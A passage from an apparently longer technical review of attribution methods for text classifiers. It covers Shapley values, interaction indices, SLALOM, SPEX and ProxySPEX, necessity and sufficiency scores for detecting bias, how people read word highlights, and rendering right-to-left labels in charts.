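All three scores are exact. In a text of 20 words, "good" belongs to 524,288 groups of words, and replacing one other word can change the interactions of half of them. In a real classifier, the separate effect of "good" can also vary, because the output for "good" alone may depend on the word's position and the number of masks around it.

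### Can a transformer be additive?

If a classifier only added up token weights, none of this would matter. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that transformers cannot work that way. An additive model has the form

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_k) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(t_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and the weight of a token may depend on its position $i$. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in every position and $b$ is zero, one "perfect" scores 1.5, two score 3.0 and three score 4.5.

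Now give a transformer a text of $k$ copies of "perfect". All copies have the same query, key and value vectors, so the softmax gives each copy a weight of $1/k$. With $u$ as the shared value vector, attention produces

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\,u = u$$

The result does not depend on the number of copies, $k$. The next layer also receives identical vectors and returns the same result for any $k$, so the final output is the same for one "perfect" as for thirty.

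The proposition is that no setting of a transformer's parameters makes it equal to an additive model on every text of up to $C$ tokens. It holds when $C$ is at least two and some token has a non-zero weight at position two or later. It covers encoders such as BERT and decoders such as GPT-2, with any number of layers and attention heads.

Two of the proof's assumptions do not hold for BERT in normal use. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. It also treats the classification token as an ordinary token, although BERT's tokenizer puts one in front of every text. If the classification token and each copy of "perfect" receive equal attention, the copies' combined weight is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The output can then grow with each added copy, but by less each time.

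Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make little difference in practice. For the classifier to be exactly additive, the layers after the attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and a network of realistic size can fit only a limited number of arbitrary input-output pairs. But an additive function is not arbitrary, so this argument makes exact additivity unlikely without ruling it out.

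The proof also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If missing tokens are replaced with mask tokens, every coalition has the same length $n$. A transformer that attends equally to all positions then computes the mean of the tokens' contributions, and multiplying that mean by the fixed $n$ gives their sum. The theorem therefore applies to deletion and attention masking, but it does not rule out an additive transformer when the length is fixed.

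Leemann and colleagues tested ordinary transformers with positional embeddings. They made up a vocabulary of ten words with weights from -1.5 to 1.5, generated random texts of about 15 words, and drew each label with log-odds equal to the sum of the weights. Simple fully connected networks learned this additive rule fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often a text repeated "perfect", and adding layers did not help. KernelSHAP should have given each "perfect" a score equal to its weight, 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, as expected when a nearly constant output is divided among more copies of the word.

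Texts that consist only of the word "perfect" hardly ever occur in such training data, so these results partly show how the models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### SLALOM's two scores

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$, and predicts the log-odds of a class as a weighted average of the values:

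$$F(t_1, \dots, t_k) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance determines its weight relative to the other tokens. Adding the same number to every importance doesn't change the output, so the method fixes the sum of the importances.

Leemann and colleagues illustrate the difference with the log-odds from a four-layer BERT model. Position-dependent additive weights can match its outputs for the first four texts below, but those weights then fix the prediction for the fifth, which is badly wrong. SLALOM needs only values of 2.5 for "perfect" and -2.6 for "worst", with equal importances.

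| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "worst" | -2.6 | -2.6 | -2.6 |
| "worst worst" | -2.5 | -2.5 | -2.6 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 | -2.6 | -0.05 |

Unequal importances produce subtler effects. In a hypothetical model, "superb" has a value of 2.0, "plot" has a value of 0.4, and "superb" gets three times the weight of "plot". The output for "superb plot" is $0.75 \times 2.0 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 1.6$. "Plot" is mildly positive alone, but adding it to "superb" lowers the output from 2.0 to 1.6. If the empty text scores zero, these two effects cancel, and the Shapley value of "plot" is $(0.4 - 0.4)/2 = 0$. SLALOM instead gives "plot" two scores, a mildly positive value and a low importance.

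SLALOM cannot represent "not good", though. A weighted average of -0.2 for "not" and 0.8 for "good" always lies between those two values, so it cannot equal the classifier's score of -0.7. SLALOM models how words dilute each other's effects, but it cannot model one word reversing the effect of another. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases and clauses.

In their tests, SLALOM still described transformers better than additive formulas. For twelve models trained on the artificial texts, its mean squared error was 11% to 72% lower than a linear model's. On real reviews, the researchers removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the new output. A version of SLALOM designed for this task had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. The comparison favours that version because it is fitted to texts with only a few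 tokens missing, whereas Shapley values also average over nearly empty texts.

The advantage disappeared when only the ranking of the tokens mattered. On film reviews, a single score derived from SLALOM's two scores tied with SHAP. Both averaged 0.032 across the three types of model (lower is better). SLALOM was faster, taking 2.0 or 3.8 seconds per text depending on the version, while SHAP took 11.6 seconds with the same 5,000 samples.

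### Dividing an output and predicting it

Leemann and colleagues criticize SHAP on the assumption that a token's score should predict the effect of removing it. The definition of a Shapley value does not guarantee this. Shapley values divide the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty texts among the tokens, and they exist for every value function, however strong the interactions. Averaging over token orders is necessary only because tokens can interact.

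Under this reply, the Shapley value remains a way to divide credit, but its sign does not reliably show whether deleting a word would raise or lower the output, a reading that many users find natural. Because "good" has a score of 0.15, these users would expect deleting it to lower the output, but deleting it raises the output by 0.5.

$R^2$ measures how well the scores predict the outputs. It is the share of the variation in the outputs over all coalitions that a formula accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a formula that always gives the average output, and negative for anything worse. For "not good", the Shapley scores predict -0.85 for "not" alone and 0.15 for "good" alone. Both predictions are off by 0.65, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.28. Starting the sum at 0.325 instead of 0 raises $R^2$ to 0.64, the highest possible for an additive formula here, without changing either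 score. However, the formula then gives -0.375 for the full phrase instead of -0.7. A low $R^2$ can therefore come from the requirement that the scores add up to the right total, as well as from interactions.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

An explanation can also report the interactions. The simplest choice is $m(T)$, but for a pair of words it uses only texts in which every other word is missing. The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's interaction over all coalitions of the other words:

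$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\right]$$

In "not very good", the interaction of "not" and "good" is -1.3 without "very" and -1.6 with it, so the index is -1.45.

Other indices treat larger groups differently. The Shapley-Taylor index sets a maximum group size and divides every larger interaction equally among the groups of that size, so that all the terms still add up to the full output. Faith-Shapley instead fits the best formula with groups up to a chosen size, much as KernelSHAP does for single tokens. With a maximum size of two, the example gives:

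| Pair | $m(T)$ | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | -1.3 | -1.45 | -1.4 |
| "very", "good" | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| "not", "very" | 0 | -0.15 | -0.1 |

The indices match on the large interaction but differ on whether "not" and "very" interact at all. A negative number can occur because one word reverses the other or because two positive words supply the same evidence.

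A full list of interactions is exact but too long to read. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce a language model's outputs with little error. They counted two kinds of interaction, one that needs all the words in a group to be present and one that needs only some of them. For a question with 13 words, 3% of the total is still about 490 interactions.

These interactions were also unstable. Qin and colleagues made small changes to the wording around a multiple-choice question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. A detailed list of interactions that is accurate for one prompt can therefore be wrong for a nearly identical one.

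### Hierarchies of phrases

Hierarchical methods such as HEDGE, which cuts a text where the interactions are weakest, shorten the list by scoring only groups that form phrases. In "not very good", the parts on either side of a cut after "not" have an interaction of $-0.6 - (-0.2) - 1.2 = -1.6$, and those on either side of a cut before "good" have an interaction of $-0.6 - (-0.1) - 0.8 = -1.3$. The second interaction is weaker, so HEDGE cuts before "good". The reader then sees scores of $-0.6$ for the phrase, $-0.1$ for "not very" and $0.8$ for "good", which show that the phrase is negative although "good" is positive.

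A binary tree over a 20-word text contains 39 single words and phrases, while the same text has 190 pairs of words and 1,140 groups of three. The tree therefore needs fewer scores, but it can only group neighbouring words. In "I do not think the film is good", the smallest phrase that contains both "not" and "good" has six words, and its score does not show which of them interact.

### Searching long texts with SPEX and ProxySPEX

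Programs that calculate every interaction up to a given size work for about 20 players, which here are words. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for the few large interactions without checking every group. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX reports the interaction between them.

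SPEX describes the outputs with a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient for each group $T$:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,v(S)$$

For the pair in "not good", the coefficient is $-1.3/4 = -0.325$. The method assumes that most coefficients are close to zero and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on masked texts in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in a few hundred sums. If large coefficients are rare, most sums contain at most one.
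2. It repeats the runs with the masking of certain words switched. This changes the sign of each coefficient in a way that depends on its group.
3. An error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication identifies the group from the signs.
4. The program subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches again.

From the coefficients it can calculate Shapley values and all the interaction indices above.

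Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews classified by DistilBERT and on two question-answering tasks with a small Llama model. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score words or sentences individually. On short inputs, it was about as accurate as methods that check every group. They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the people, and it answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

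The main drawback of SPEX is the number of model runs it requires. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five words in a 100-word text. That is few compared with the 75 million possible groups of five words, but far more than most analysts use for an explanation.

When a group of words has a large interaction coefficient, the groups that leave out one of its words usually do too. In the film reviews and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80% of such smaller groups. Sets of decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the coefficients from the trees.

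ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. On four datasets, its predictions were about 15% to 25% better on average than those of LASSO, a linear regression that sets small weights to zero. The tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for a review of $n = 300$ words. Butler and colleagues used LASSO for comparison because SHAP had done much worse in the earlier SPEX tests, with an $R^2$ below zero. Shapley values are not designed to maximise $R^2$, as the "not good" calculation shows, so SHAP's low score is better evidence of how well they predict than of whether they divide the credit correctly.

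Both evaluations measure accuracy on random masks that hide each word with probability one half. Almost every masked version of a 300-word review therefore keeps between 124 and 176 words. A high $R^2$ means that the explanation predicts the classifier's output on reviews missing about half their words, but its predictions may be less accurate when only one word is changed.

The output also takes effort to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to reach its best accuracy, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a "persistent semantic gap" in SPEX. Human annotators marked the evidence for each answer as a flat list, so agreement with that list cannot confirm that the model combines the evidence as an interaction describes. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested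 on only a few datasets.

### Exact games for short texts

Such a search is unnecessary for short texts. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) calculated complete coalition games for two typed decision models, which receive the possible answers as text along with the input and return a probability for each answer. Laya has open weights and uses a BERT-type encoder, while Jev is available only through an online service.

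The inputs were 1,000 short requests in Portuguese and 1,000 in English, each with five possible intents. In requests of up to eight words, each word was a player. Longer requests were split into eight stretches of neighbouring words, and each stretch was a player. For every coalition, at most 256 per request, Brom deleted the missing players and ran the models on the remaining text, with the log-odds of the chosen answer as the value function. The success criteria were fixed before the analysis.

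In four tests with Laya, a formula with one term per player and one per pair, fitted to all the outputs, explained a median of 86% to 93% of their variation, above the criterion of 60%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the formula has many terms for so few outputs. With six players, it has 21 terms besides the constant and 64 outputs to fit, so it would explain about a third of the variation even in pure noise, which is still far below the medians observed.

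Calculating $m(T)$ for every group and then dropping the groups of three or more worked much worse, with a median $R^2$ below zero. The remaining interactions come from the shortest texts, and errors build up when they are applied to longer texts. In "not very good", dropping the three-word interaction gives -0.3 instead of -0.6. With eight players, there are 219 groups of three or more to drop. An analyst who wants an explanation using only single words and pairs should therefore fit it to the model's outputs.

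Computing the exact Shapley values also took fewer model runs, with a median of 64 per request against 514 for KernelSHAP at the setting Brom used. The exact values ranked the players well despite the interactions. Deleting players in that order lowered the log-odds faster than about 92% of all possible orders did. HEDGE did equally well, and leave-one-out was one of the two worst methods.

Brom's finding that pairs are enough is compatible with the larger interactions that SPEX found in longer texts. When a long text is divided into eight stretches of words, "not" and "good" may fall into the same stretch, and their interaction then counts as that stretch's separate effect. The finding applies to requests of a few words and to coarse divisions of longer ones, but it does not show how many words interact in a film review.

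### When the model rounds its probabilities

Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, which makes log-odds inaccurate near certainty. If the probability were 0.9999 for a full request and 0.996 without one of its words, removing the word would lower the log-odds by 3.7, but Jev would return 1.00 both times. It returned 1.00 for the full text in 71% to 79% of the requests.

Since Jev's exact probabilities are unknown, Brom rounded Laya's in the same way and checked whether 90% intervals contained the exact Shapley values. Intervals from a Bayesian method designed for rounded data contained 64% of the values in Portuguese and 72% in English. Those from a version of KernelSHAP with uncertainty estimates contained 59% and 63%, although they had contained close to 90% without rounding. More model runs would not solve this, because a probability reported as 1.00 sets no upper limit on the log-odds.

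In 60% to 70% of Jev's decisions, the rounded outputs were still enough to prove that removing at least one particular player would lower the log-odds. They were enough to identify the player whose removal would lower the log-odds most in only 17% to 21% of decisions.

Rounding interfered less with detecting redundant evidence, where either of two words is enough for the decision. Brom trained Laya on requests with invented words, including two that each signalled the same intent. From rounded probabilities, the Shapley interaction index recognised the redundant pair with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect), HEDGE with 0.89, and the Bayesian method with only 0.30. Even with unrounded probabilities, $m(T)$ reached only 0.63, perhaps because it relies on a few very short texts while the index averages over many. Brom also planted a word that decided an intent alone and a pair that did so only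 together, but the trained model's interactions did not reliably match those two rules. The test therefore supports using the index and HEDGE to find redundant words, but not to tell the other cases apart.

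## What "important" can mean for a word

If either of two words is enough for a decision, deleting one of them changes nothing. One reader might call that word unimportant because the classifier manages without it. Another might call it important because it would be enough by itself. They disagree because "important" can refer to three different quantities:

- The removal effect is the word's leave-one-out score, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$.
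- The separate effect is what the word does alone, $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$.
- The average contribution is the Shapley value.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many explanation methods, notes that the removal effect and the separate effect each use a single marginal contribution. The Shapley value includes both, but in a 20-word text each has only 5% of the weight.

### Two games with the same scores

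Suppose a complaint classifier returns 1 for "awful, broken" if at least one of the words is present, and a classifier for delivery problems returns 1 for "late parcel" only if both words are present.

| | "awful, broken": either word is enough | "late parcel": both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no words | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one word | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
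| Removal effect of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Separate effect of each word | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In "awful, broken", the word that joins first gets all the credit. In "late parcel", as in "Himalayas trek", the word that joins second gets it. Averaged over both orders, "awful", "broken", "late" and "parcel" therefore each score 1/2. An interaction score would distinguish the two texts, because it is -1 for "awful, broken" and +1 for "late parcel".

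The same thing happens in longer texts. Ten words each score 0.1 whether any one of them is enough or all ten are needed. A reader may take 0.1 for a minor influence, but when all ten are needed, deleting any one of them brings the output down to 0.

Because they are averages, Shapley values miss none of the four words in these examples, while removal effects miss both words in "awful, broken" and separate effects miss both in "late parcel". *Explaining by Removing* favours Shapley values partly because removing words one at a time can give scores near zero to words that matter a great deal as a group. Shapley values are therefore useful for shortlisting words, but not for predicting what a particular edit will do.

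### Debugging and contesting a decision

A developer debugging a classifier usually starts from a text it misclassified. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-content detection, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term in comments that the classifier had wrongly labelled toxic, although the word was harmless in context. A high Shapley value suggests that such a word may have caused the error. The developer can check this by deleting the word from the comment, and can put it into harmless sentences to see whether it is likely to cause other errors.

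Someone whose post has been blocked wants to know what change would reverse the decision. For that, they need to compare removal effects with the threshold for blocking. If a site blocks posts that score above 0.5 and a post scores 0.9, deleting a word with a removal effect of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.6, so the post stays blocked.

When the evidence is redundant, deleting any single word may not change the decision, and the useful answer is the smallest set of words whose removal brings the post below the threshold. Testing every pair in a 20-word post takes 190 model runs. Shapley values are a poor substitute because they are the same for "awful, broken" and "late parcel", even though reversing the decision requires deleting both words of the first pair and only one of the second.

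### Necessity, sufficiency and bias

To find bias, an analyst needs to know whether a word such as "Muslims" triggers a hate-speech label in texts where it should not. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure this with two scores per word. Let $f$ be the classifier, $y$ the label it gave and $y'$ the other label. Let $a$ be the word in position $i$, $a'$ a replacement for it, and $c$ a text similar to the original. Then

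$$\text{necessity} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

The necessity of a word $a$ is the chance that the label changes when another word replaces $a$. Its sufficiency is the chance that putting $a$ into a similar text with the other label switches that text to the original label. For a perfect classifier, "women" would have high necessity in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It would have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

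The program estimates simplified versions of these scores. It masks random groups of words, fills the gaps with phrases from a language model, and runs the classifier on about 100 altered texts per word. Balkır and colleagues trained the language model only on neutral posts, because a model trained on all posts might fill the gaps around "Muslims" with something hateful. The classifier would then correctly label the text hateful, regardless of what it had learned about the word.

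They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using labels for hate speech in one version and for abuse in general in the other. They scored "women" and "Muslims" in hateful test sentences, then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or supportive sentences about the same group. In four cases the average SHAP scores were nearly equal:

| Training data and label | Word | SHAP score | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
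|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | "women" | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | "Muslims" | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta, abuse | "Muslims" | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | "women" | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |

Four cases had similar SHAP scores, between 0.36 and 0.42, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 78%. Sufficiency ranked these cases correctly by false alarm rate. SHAP was still informative overall. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, the rank correlation with the false alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.98 for sufficiency.

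Sufficiency has a built-in advantage in this comparison because its estimate places the group's name among words from a model of neutral posts, which is close to counting false alarms directly. An analyst who already suspects particular words can skip the scores and run the classifier on harmless sentences that contain them.

Low necessity pointed to a different fault, which was flagging hostility that isn't aimed at people. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The classifier trained on Vidgen's hate labels had the highest necessity, 0.96 and 0.97 for the two groups, and flagged none of those sentences.

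### When a score is close to zero

In "not good", two opposite effects left "good" with a small score, but such effects can also cancel completely. Suppose a sentiment classifier returns 0 for an empty text, -0.2 for "hardly", -0.6 for "bad" and 0.4 for "hardly bad". "Bad" lowers the output by 0.6 when added first and raises it by 0.6 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. A display would leave it uncoloured, although deleting it from the phrase changes the output from 0.4 to -0.2.

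A word that the classifier ignores also scores 0, but the standard deviation of its marginal contributions is 0, compared with 0.6 for "bad". Reporting the standard deviation next to the score would therefore distinguish the two words.

Some readers take a small score to mean that an input has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022) cite a clinical study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for drug trials had no effect on the survival results. They prove that this inference is unsafe in general, and so is the inference that raising an input with a positive score will raise the output.

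Their theorem treats the user as someone running a statistical test, who must use the scores alone to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". It covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the full output and treat inputs separately when the model does. If the class of models is flexible enough, some models share the same scores but behave in opposite ways, so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

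The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, so scores may still often be informative in practice, as they were for Balkır and colleagues. The proof also assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a token that is only present or missing has just two. For such tokens, "hardly bad" is already a counterexample. If the edit replaces "bad" with a new word, as in "hardly good", the score for "bad" contains no information about the edit's effect, because the calculation never ran the classifier on "good".

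Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then querying the model directly. For text, this often takes little compute, because testing one deletion or substitution requires only one more model run.

### When the cue is a missing word

Some decisions depend on a word that is not in the text. Suppose a spam filter returns 0 for messages that contain "unsubscribe" and 1 for all others. For a message without the word, the output is 1 for every coalition, including the empty one, so every token scores 0 and the base value equals the output. These scores are exact, but they don't show that adding "unsubscribe" would get the message through.

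*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in image classifiers, which may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. It proposes computing the scores for a class on inputs from other classes. For the spam filter, this means explaining the "spam" output for legitimate messages, where "unsubscribe" is present and scores -1.

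This works only if the analyst's sample includes texts with the relevant word, and Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score can also be noise. Missing cues may also make explanations less stable. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) found in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* that explanations varied more between retrained models for a class defined by the absence of a name.

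### How people read highlighted words

Most displays colour the background of each word, more strongly for higher scores. Readers can misjudge these colours even when the scores are exact. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured words at random to separate these misjudgements from errors in calculating the scores. Any pattern in the readers' answers then had to come from the text, the display or the readers themselves.

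Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 English review sentences with coloured words and believed that the colours explained a sentiment classifier. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings. A statistical model then estimated how each factor influenced the ratings, while accounting for the other factors and for differences between participants.

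Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should, but several other factors also mattered:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise came from the larger coloured area behind longer words.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered.
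- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the session.

One participant rated a full stop only 3 out of 7 despite its red colour, because they did not see why it would matter. That may be a sensible view of language, but the question was about the model, and a classifier can depend on punctuation.

A second study had 25 German speakers rate sentences for a supposed fact-checking model, yielding 3,750 ratings. Word length, sentence length and sentence order again affected the ratings, as did capital letters and a word's position and grammatical role. A third study used real Integrated Gradients scores and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 participants. Of these distortions, only word length appeared in all three studies.

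The third study also tested two corrections. The first replaced the colours with bars of equal width above the words, which removed the effect of word length. The second used the statistical model from the first study to strengthen colours that people were likely to underrate and weaken those they were likely to overrate. The second correction removed the upward drift during the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Most of the other effects remained under both corrections, including the influence of a word's rank within the sentence.

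The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences, coloured at random for 64 participants and according to a transformer's SHAP scores for another 36. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the clearest influence within a phrase came from the word on the right. Word length affected the ratings in both groups. These experiments show that lay readers can misread highlights, but professionals who use them every day may differ.

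### Preference for written explanations

More recently, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare token highlights with written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the tokens, and a language model wrote the explanations. On a scale from -2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), participants on average favored the written explanations for satisfaction (1.33), understandability (1.31), trust (1.22) and mental effort (0.83). Many participants found the highlights arbitrary.

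These numbers measure preference. Naveed and colleagues prompted the language model to decide for itself whether the review was fake, and to give the kinds of reasons that people had mentioned in earlier interviews. Its text could therefore be convincing without describing the classifier behind the highlights, and the researchers did not test faithfulness. Several ratings were also almost interchangeable (satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99), so they amount to little more than one overall rating.

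Fake reviews are hard to explain with highlights because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. Naveed and colleagues expect highlights to work better for tasks such as sentiment classification, where single words provide more of the evidence. Some participants wanted both formats together, with a short note on why each highlighted word mattered.

People may also give too little attention to the words a display leaves unmarked. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants found Shapley-based highlights of programming prompts useful, but one worried about accepting code that did the highlighted things well and left out the rest.

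### Charts in right-to-left languages

A chart can also display the words themselves incorrectly. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) studied SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Hebrew, which are all written from right to left. Both tools pass their labels to the plotting library Matplotlib. Until a new version came out in June 2026, the scores beside the labels were correct, but Matplotlib drew the letters in the wrong order and, in the three languages with joined letters, failed to join them.

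For each language, Zia and Malik drew 200 words as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to recover the word, divided by the word's length. A rate of 0 means a perfect reading, and a rate near 1 means the label is unreadable.

| Language | Old version, no fix | Old version, common fix | New version, no fix | New version, common fix | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
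|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The common fix joins and reorders the letters before passing them to the plotting library. It failed for Urdu because it substitutes special characters that the usual style of Urdu font lacks. The new version of Matplotlib reorders the letters itself, so a program that still applies the fix reverses them twice and makes the labels unreadable again, without any error message. Zia and Malik's package, SHAP-RTL, draws the labels separately and works with both versions.

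The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition software, which had error rates of 0.374 and 0.236 even on larger, correctly drawn words. The test did not involve human readers, and the charts still run from left to right after the correction.

Unreadable labels and noisy scores need different fixes, because more computation can only help with the scores. An analyst can tell the two problems apart by printing the words and scores as plain text. If that list is correct but the chart is not, the problem is in the display.

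Transformers add a difficulty that Zia and Malik avoided by using simple classifiers based on whole words and two-word phrases. A fragment of an Arabic-script word has no valid written form of its own, so even software that renders the script correctly cannot make a chart of subword scores properly readable. In these languages, the players need to be whole words for the sake of the labels as well as the scores.

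## Scoring phrases and sentences, and averaging over texts

Players can also be longer than words. A film review of 230 words may have only ten sentences, and ten scores are quicker to compute and easier to read than 230. However, a sentence score hides differences between the words in the sentence. Averaging each word's score over many texts also condenses token scores, but it hides how the word's score varies from text to text.

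### Direct and summed scores

An analyst can score sentences directly, by treating each one as a player and removing only whole sentences, or indirectly, by adding up the scores of the tokens in each sentence. *groupShapley* (2021) calls these sums "post-grouped Shapley" values and shows that they equal the direct scores only under certain conditions.

As with subwords, the two methods divide interactions differently. Suppose an interaction of 0.6 requires three words: "silly" in one sentence, and "loved" and "anyway" in the next. Each token gets 0.2, so summing token values gives 0.2 for the first sentence and 0.4 for the second. With sentences as players, each sentence gets 0.3.

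An interaction between just two words in different sentences doesn't make the two scores differ, because both methods give each sentence half of it. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) reaches the same result for any groups of inputs, and suggests using the gap between the two scores to measure more complex interactions between groups. This works for exact scores, but the gap between estimated scores also includes sampling error.

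Some researchers average the token scores instead of adding them, as in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025). Averaging lowers the score of a sentence with many neutral words, just as it does for a word with neutral subwords. The paper notes that methods that remove text can score sentences directly.

### Ten runs on the same text

The most detailed comparison of token and sentence scores comes from Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on three tasks:

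- IMDB: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The reviews average 232 words and 10 sentences.
- Medical: assigning a medical abstract to one of five conditions. The abstracts average 184 words and 8 sentences.
- Wiki: deciding whether a Wikipedia article has a promotional or a neutral tone. The articles average 2,603 words and 117 sentences, far more than the 512 tokens BERT accepts.

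They explained 1,000 test texts per task with KernelSHAP, replacing missing tokens with the unknown token. To measure stability, they took the top 25% of tokens or sentences from each of two explanations and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. This overlap ranges from 0% when the lists share nothing to 100% when they are identical.

The table shows the overlap for sentences minus the overlap for tokens, in percentage points. Each entry gives the range of the median difference across the four models.

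| Task | Ten repeated runs, direct scores | Ten repeated runs, summed scores | Retrained model, direct scores | Untrained model, direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | +62 to +67 | -5 to 0 | +5 to +22 | -17 to +14 |
| Medical | +25 to +65 | -2 to +13 | +9 to +17 | -17 to +2 |
| Wiki | +12 to +36 | -17 to +8 | -25 to -4 | -44 to -6 |

When Zafar and colleagues explained each text ten times with the same model, direct sentence scores were more stable than token scores in all twelve combinations of task and model. Much of this difference comes from the sampling budget, which was 2,048 coalitions plus two per player. A review of ten sentences has only 1,024 possible coalitions, so a budget of 2,068 could cover most of the important ones. For a review of 300 tokens, the budget was 2,648 out of $2^{300}$ possible coalitions.

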